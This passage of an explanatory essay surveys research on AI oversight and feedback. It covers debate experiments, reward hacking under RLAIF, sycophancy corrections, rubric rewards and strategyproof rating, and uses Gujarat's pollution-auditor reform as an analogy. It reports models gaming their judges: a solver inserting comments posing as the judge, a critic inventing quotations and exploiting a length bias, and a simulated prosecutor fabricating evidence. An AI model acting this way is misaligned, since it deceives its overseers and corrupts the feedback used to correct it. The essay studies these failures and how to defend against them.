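Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly with best-of-N. For each turn, another model that had not read the story picked, from several candidates, the argument most likely to convince a judge. This selection did not reward truth. Yet with two debaters, greater persuasiveness led to more accurate verdicts, because the models improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Verdicts became less accurate when a single adviser argued without an opponent, because arguments for wrong answers improved more. The judges were language models, so these trends may not hold for people.

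The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise make up a different story in which its answer was correct. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates on questions from the same collection, with only one or two turns, had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that critics have questioned the comparison between debate and a single adviser. An ordinary chatbot chooses its own answer, so forcing an adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time may exaggerate the benefit of debate. But the forced adviser is a fair stand-in for a model whose sponsor chooses the answer, such as the flight-booking assistants instructed to favour certain airlines.

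### Debates without a hidden text

Later experiments tested debate on real-world factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows the accuracy of human judges before and after they read or took part in each exchange.

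| Subject | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known developments | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Both experiments favour debate, but the second result is weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The debate group's accuracy started below 50%, so answering by coin toss would have raised it by nearly nine points. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is only modestly better than chance.

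Language models were less reliable as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help, but combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetoric can sway a verdict when the evidence stays the same. Each of 369 people read a debate between two models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side tried to sway readers by anchoring them on an early impression or by using logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. This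 happened even though participants earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit.

The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might matter less. Only one side used tricks in each debate, and the effects might partly cancel if both sides did. But that would require two equally skilled debaters, so the problem of unequal resources would remain.

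A critic can also fail because the judge does less checking of its own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), stronger models solved programming and logic problems and weaker models judged the answers, with or without a critic. In three of five pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and its presence made the judge less likely to check the answer. In one of these, the judge had verified 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16 to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

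One critique helped as much as a longer exchange, so using a critic can take less computation. On the programming problems, the researchers also tested a second adviser that argued for its own solution. It helped less than a critic did, so the benefit did not come simply from running a second model.

### Training on the outcome of a debate

These experiments tested models without training them on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports an experiment that did train on them. RLAIF replaces the human raters in RLHF with an AI judge. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved maths problems, and a weaker model judged eight times whether each final answer was correct. In the standard set-up, the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic,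 which argued against the solution and whose reward was the remaining share of verdicts.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers, and it made more difference later in training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters to a developer who has no correct answers to measure against and so cannot tell when to stop training.

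However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote at length and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions had little lasting effect, because objecting earned more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved the results, although the replies also became aggressive.

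Kenton and colleagues believe that players trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite concurrent work in which debate training increased accuracy but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Their own results cover only maths, where each problem has a definite answer, and they expect persuasive errors to be harder to detect on subjective questions.

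### Competition without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred, with no critic. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Competing for approval therefore doesn't replace having someone examine the claims. Models compete for votes on Chatbot Arena and for simulated customers in El and Zou's study, but they don't respond to their rivals' claims in either setting. The simulated Old Bailey prosecutor that learned to fabricate evidence had to convince a juror but faced no defence lawyer.

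Most people who use a chatbot hear from only one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept its answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. It cites experiments in which the adviser caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. Sales assistants, ads written into answers and models trained to change political opinions also have no opponent to challenge them. More capable models may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

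### What a feedback supplier would need

A supplier that wanted to reward persuasion without corrupting the model would need three things:

1. an opponent that gains by exposing errors and has similar skill and resources;
2. evidence that the judge can check;
3. a judge who is rewarded for being right.

A company paid to promote a sleep supplement has little reason to train a strong critic, because it would profit from a weak one. A rival supplement maker would not be enough either, for the reason given earlier. The critic would have to come from someone who gains when customers avoid useless products, such as a health insurer or a consumer group.

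Quotation software could confirm that a claim about the supplement came from a published trial, but it could not reveal a trial that the manufacturer had never published, and the critic could not quote one. The evidence that both sides can check therefore has to include the unfavourable results, or they will argue from the same biased selection.

The judge's reward matters because a judge who benefits from sales, or simply enjoys agreement, can favour the wrong side even after hearing a good case against it. Paying judges for correct verdicts removes that motive, but it doesn't make them able to find the truth. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgements, yet the evaluators still approved more wrong answers after the models were trained. Such payments also require someone to establish the right answer independently in at least some cases, as the experiment with auditors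 in Gujarat did.

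## Making accuracy pay: auditors in Gujarat and changes to how feedback is collected

The auditors in the Gujarat experiment measured factory pollution. Like many raters, they were paid by people with a stake in what they reported.

### How factories bought favourable reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, but the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

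*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which factories could choose lenient auditors. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an average audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

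With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

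Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings within the limit, auditors against re-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' average reading relative to re-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

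Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories in the reformed group also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Penalties explain this pattern, since the regulator threatened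 closure or cut off utilities after more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but after fewer than 10% of those just over it.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still sell a false report. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks.

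Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. But the bonus began for every factory in the reformed group at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. The higher fee alone is a poor explanation, because it rose by about 21,000 rupees while taking proper measurements added about 26,000 rupees in costs.

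### Choosing, paying and re-checking raters

Suppose a retailer runs a shopping assistant and supplies ratings of its conversations to an AI developer. The retailer is like the factory, the raters like the auditors, and the developer like the regulator. To copy the Gujarat reform, the developer would draw raters from a common pool and assign conversations to them at random. The retailer could then not give more work to raters whose choices matched its customer satisfaction scores. It could still influence the ratings by choosing which conversations to send, so the developer would also have to sample the conversations at random.

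The developer would also pay the raters itself and make careful work worth their time. Suppose a rater who judges by tone gets 30% of difficult comparisons wrong, while one who looks up the facts gets 5% wrong but spends an extra $1.50 worth of time on each. If the developer re-checks a fifth of the comparisons, looking up the facts avoids a detected error only 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.25). A detected error must therefore cost the rater more than $30 to make the extra work worthwhile, far more than anyone earns from one comparison. Raising the fee doesn't directly change this calculation, because careless raters receive it too, but it gives raters more to lose if the developer drops those who make too many errors.

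Opinions are harder to re-check than pollution. An engineering college can measure the same waste water again, but a rater cannot be wrong about which response they prefer. A second rater who also has two minutes and no sources will often repeat the first one's mistake. Re-checkers would need time, access to evidence and a question with a right answer, such as which response is more accurate.

A developer need not re-check every rating. Suppose a supplier's raters prefer agreement with users' false beliefs 56% of the time, and careful independent raters would do so 50% of the time. The developer already has all the supplier's ratings, so it needs only enough independent ones to estimate the 50% figure accurately. About 625 would make the gap three times the standard error. A gap of two points would require about 5,600, which a large developer could still afford.

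The comparison with Gujarat does not hold when the developer itself gains from favourable ratings. OpenAI used its own users' approval to train and select GPT-4o, so it was in the position of both the factory and the regulator. Letting such a developer choose and pay independent raters would not remove the conflict of interest. Even accurate ratings would not help if the developer ignored them, just as accurate audits did little to clean up factories that expected no penalty.

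### Raters who wrote the question

On Chatbot Arena and in ChatGPT, the person rating a response has usually also written the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the resulting reward and model more sycophantic than ratings from independent people would. Any rater may reward agreement because it seems kind to the user. A rater may also share the user's mistake and prefer the response that matches their own belief. This is more likely when the rater wrote the prompt, because someone who writes a mistaken belief into a prompt usually holds it, while a stranger may not.

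Independent raters would protect a reward much better from rare mistakes than from common ones. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing response 80% of the time and everyone else does so 40% of the time. If one person in ten holds it, independent raters would choose agreement in 44% of comparisons. Training at β = 5 would then cut agreement from 30% to 11%, whereas the prompt authors' own ratings would raise it to nearly 100%. If nine in ten people hold the misconception, independent raters would still choose agreement 76% of the time.

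Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and comparing datasets such as Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena can't settle it because they differ in too many other ways. A direct test would show the same pairs of responses to the person who wrote the prompt and to a stranger, and compare their choices when the person who wrote the prompt is mistaken.

Independent rating also has a drawback, because a stranger has to guess what a prompt's author wanted and whether the response provided it, which the author already knows. A developer could use prompt authors' ratings to judge whether a response was useful and clear, and send factual disagreements to independent raters with time to investigate.

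### Subtracting the reward for agreement

Developers can also correct a biased reward after collecting the ratings. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × r) among agreeing responses / average of exp(β × r) among correcting responses)

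If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because training would not have increased agreement anyway.

In the opening example, a 60% preference for agreement gave agreeing responses an advantage of 0.405 points. At β = 5, the ratio in the formula is 7.59, and ln(7.59)/5 is again 0.405. Subtracting that amount cancels the advantage, so the model ends with 30% agreement instead of 76%.

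The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing response by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Training can still favour clear responses over muddled ones, both among those that agree and among those that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree with the false belief no more than the original model did, the model trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

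The penalty prevents amplification but does not remove existing agreement. Reducing that agreement to 10% in the same example would require a penalty of about 0.675.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose half of these prompts have a reward gap of 0.6 and half have a gap of 0.2, and the model starts at 30% agreement on both. A shared penalty of about 0.44 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the prompts with the larger gap and falls to 11% on the others.

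The larger difficulty is recognising agreement, which requires the developer to know that the user is wrong and that the response endorses the error. A penalty applied when the user is right would teach the model to contradict correct statements. Endorsement can also be subtle, as when a response mentions only the facts that suit the user's view. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing response in six. The missed responses keep their full advantage, so at β = 5 the overall share of agreeing responses still rises from 30% to about 47%, and 60% of those are ones the detector misses.

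Shapira and colleagues proposed this correction in theory but did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Rubrics that labels cannot reverse

A reward model normally returns a single score, without showing which qualities of a response raised or lowered it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward whose parts a developer can read and change. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used the 89 most relevant in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of a language model's scores on these criteria, as with other rubrics.

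The researchers estimated the weights from rankings that three open-weight models made under the same principles. The principles discourage sycophancy, but its weight was positive for Google's Gemma 3, near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's preference for sycophancy would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here it was one number that the researchers could change.

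They measured the effect by asking a model to rate the same poem or mathematical solution after the user said they liked or disliked it. Models trained with a stronger penalty for sycophancy changed their ratings less in response to the user's opinion. This also held for written arguments, which the models had not been trained on. Some sensitivity remained, partly because the grader's scores were imprecise.

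Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that allowed no negative weights on desirable behaviours and no positive weights on undesirable ones. The rankings could still determine how much each criterion mattered, but not whether it counted for or against a response. Results were broadly similar. Under this rule, the weight on sycophancy could rise no higher than zero, even though Gemma preferred it. That would remove the direct reward without adding a penalty, and a related criterion such as warmth might still reward some of the same responses.

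In another test, the researchers deliberately biased preference labels towards job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with standard reward models learned much of the bias, while those trained with rubric-based rewards learned little, whether or not the signs were fixed. The rubric could record that a response treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so it could not directly represent a preference for the stereotype.

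Fixed signs protect a rubric from its raters but not from its author, who could make the bias permanent by listing "avoids contentious corrections" as a desirable behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues also used adjustable weights to move models' political positions to the left or right, including on topics absent from training. An owner who wanted a partisan model could do the same, although an outsider with access to the weights could at least see it.

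The training applied fairly little optimization pressure, since the model learned to imitate the highest-reward response from a fixed set. The experiments do not show whether the rubric would still work if a model could keep searching for responses that exploit its gaps.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may misreport their preferences in order to change the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that remove this incentive. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

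An example adapted from their proof shows how a rater can gain by exaggerating. One rater cares only about persuasiveness and another only about accuracy. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, while a sales pitch scores 0.75 on persuasiveness and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But the first rater can pretend to dislike accuracy as much as the other likes it. The two opinions on accuracy then cancel out, and the sales pitch wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

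Using the median can prevent this when there are more raters. Suppose three raters give accuracy weights of 0, 1 and 1. If the rater who doesn't care about accuracy reports −1 instead of 0, the average weight falls from 0.67 to 0.33, but the median remains 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's weights from their comparisons, take the median for each quality, and choose the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. Under certain conditions, the limit on how much a rater can gain by misreporting roughly halves when each rater supplies four times as many comparisons.

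Removing the incentive completely can leave raters much less satisfied with the model. The researchers prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the satisfaction that the best model would give them. With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. Without further assumptions, such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. The median avoids this result because it is only approximately strategyproof and because the researchers assume that the model can vary each quality freely. The work is theoretical and covers only rewards that are weighted sums of known qualities.

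The median also solves a different problem from the one in most of the earlier cases, where raters honestly preferred agreement or could not tell that a claim was false. The median would still reflect such a preference. It could protect a developer from a few raters with an agenda, but a supplier who chose 21 of the 40 raters could control it.

### Checking the answer instead of the rater

When software can check the whole answer, as with the maths problems in the debate experiment, a developer can avoid raters' biases entirely. But many questions have answers that software can only partly check. If a developer rewards a model for both correct quotations and user approval, the model may learn to quote accurately while choosing quotations that please users.

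### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found such a shift when they tried to correct a reward model's bias toward long answers (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). They trained a small Llama model with a length penalty and compared it with versions trained without one, repeating each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
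| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty controlled length as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged the model from expressing doubt, because doing so takes extra words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice answers would have concluded that the fix had worked.

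The model did not become measurably more sycophantic in this experiment, but a penalty on length could still favour sycophantic responses. The researchers also examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Training changes which responses the language model produces, and the new ones may exploit a weakness that the test set didn't reveal. The researchers reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out.

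As a remedy, they recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, from at least two different starting models, and then measuring at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the responses. This can still miss a bias that nobody thought to measure. The same problem could affect the agreement penalty and the rubric, and Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could shift to any behaviour their criteria omit. Lamparth worked on both studies.

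### Who would ask for accurate feedback

The reform in Gujarat depended on a cooperative regulator and on researchers who could raise the auditors' fees. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. The public received those benefits while factories, auditors and the regulator bore the costs, so a factory acting in its own interest would not have paid for the reform.

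J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and re-checks in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to set auditors' fees in advance. J-PAL is the research network whose members ran the experiment, and 3ie helped to fund it, so both have an interest in showing that it had an effect.

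India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment. But an auditor's duties under the rules also include audits assigned by the project's own operator, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid, although they forbid other financial ties between auditors and the businesses they inspect.

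An AI developer that buys ratings from a retailer has reason to re-check them, since users may blame the developer for bad advice. A developer whose income rises with user approval has less reason to re-check ratings it collects itself. Pressure to do so would have to come from someone harmed by wrong answers, such as a hospital that uses the model. The hospital could make its contract depend on independent re-checks of a random sample of the training comparisons, and pay the checkers itself so that the developer doesn't choose them.
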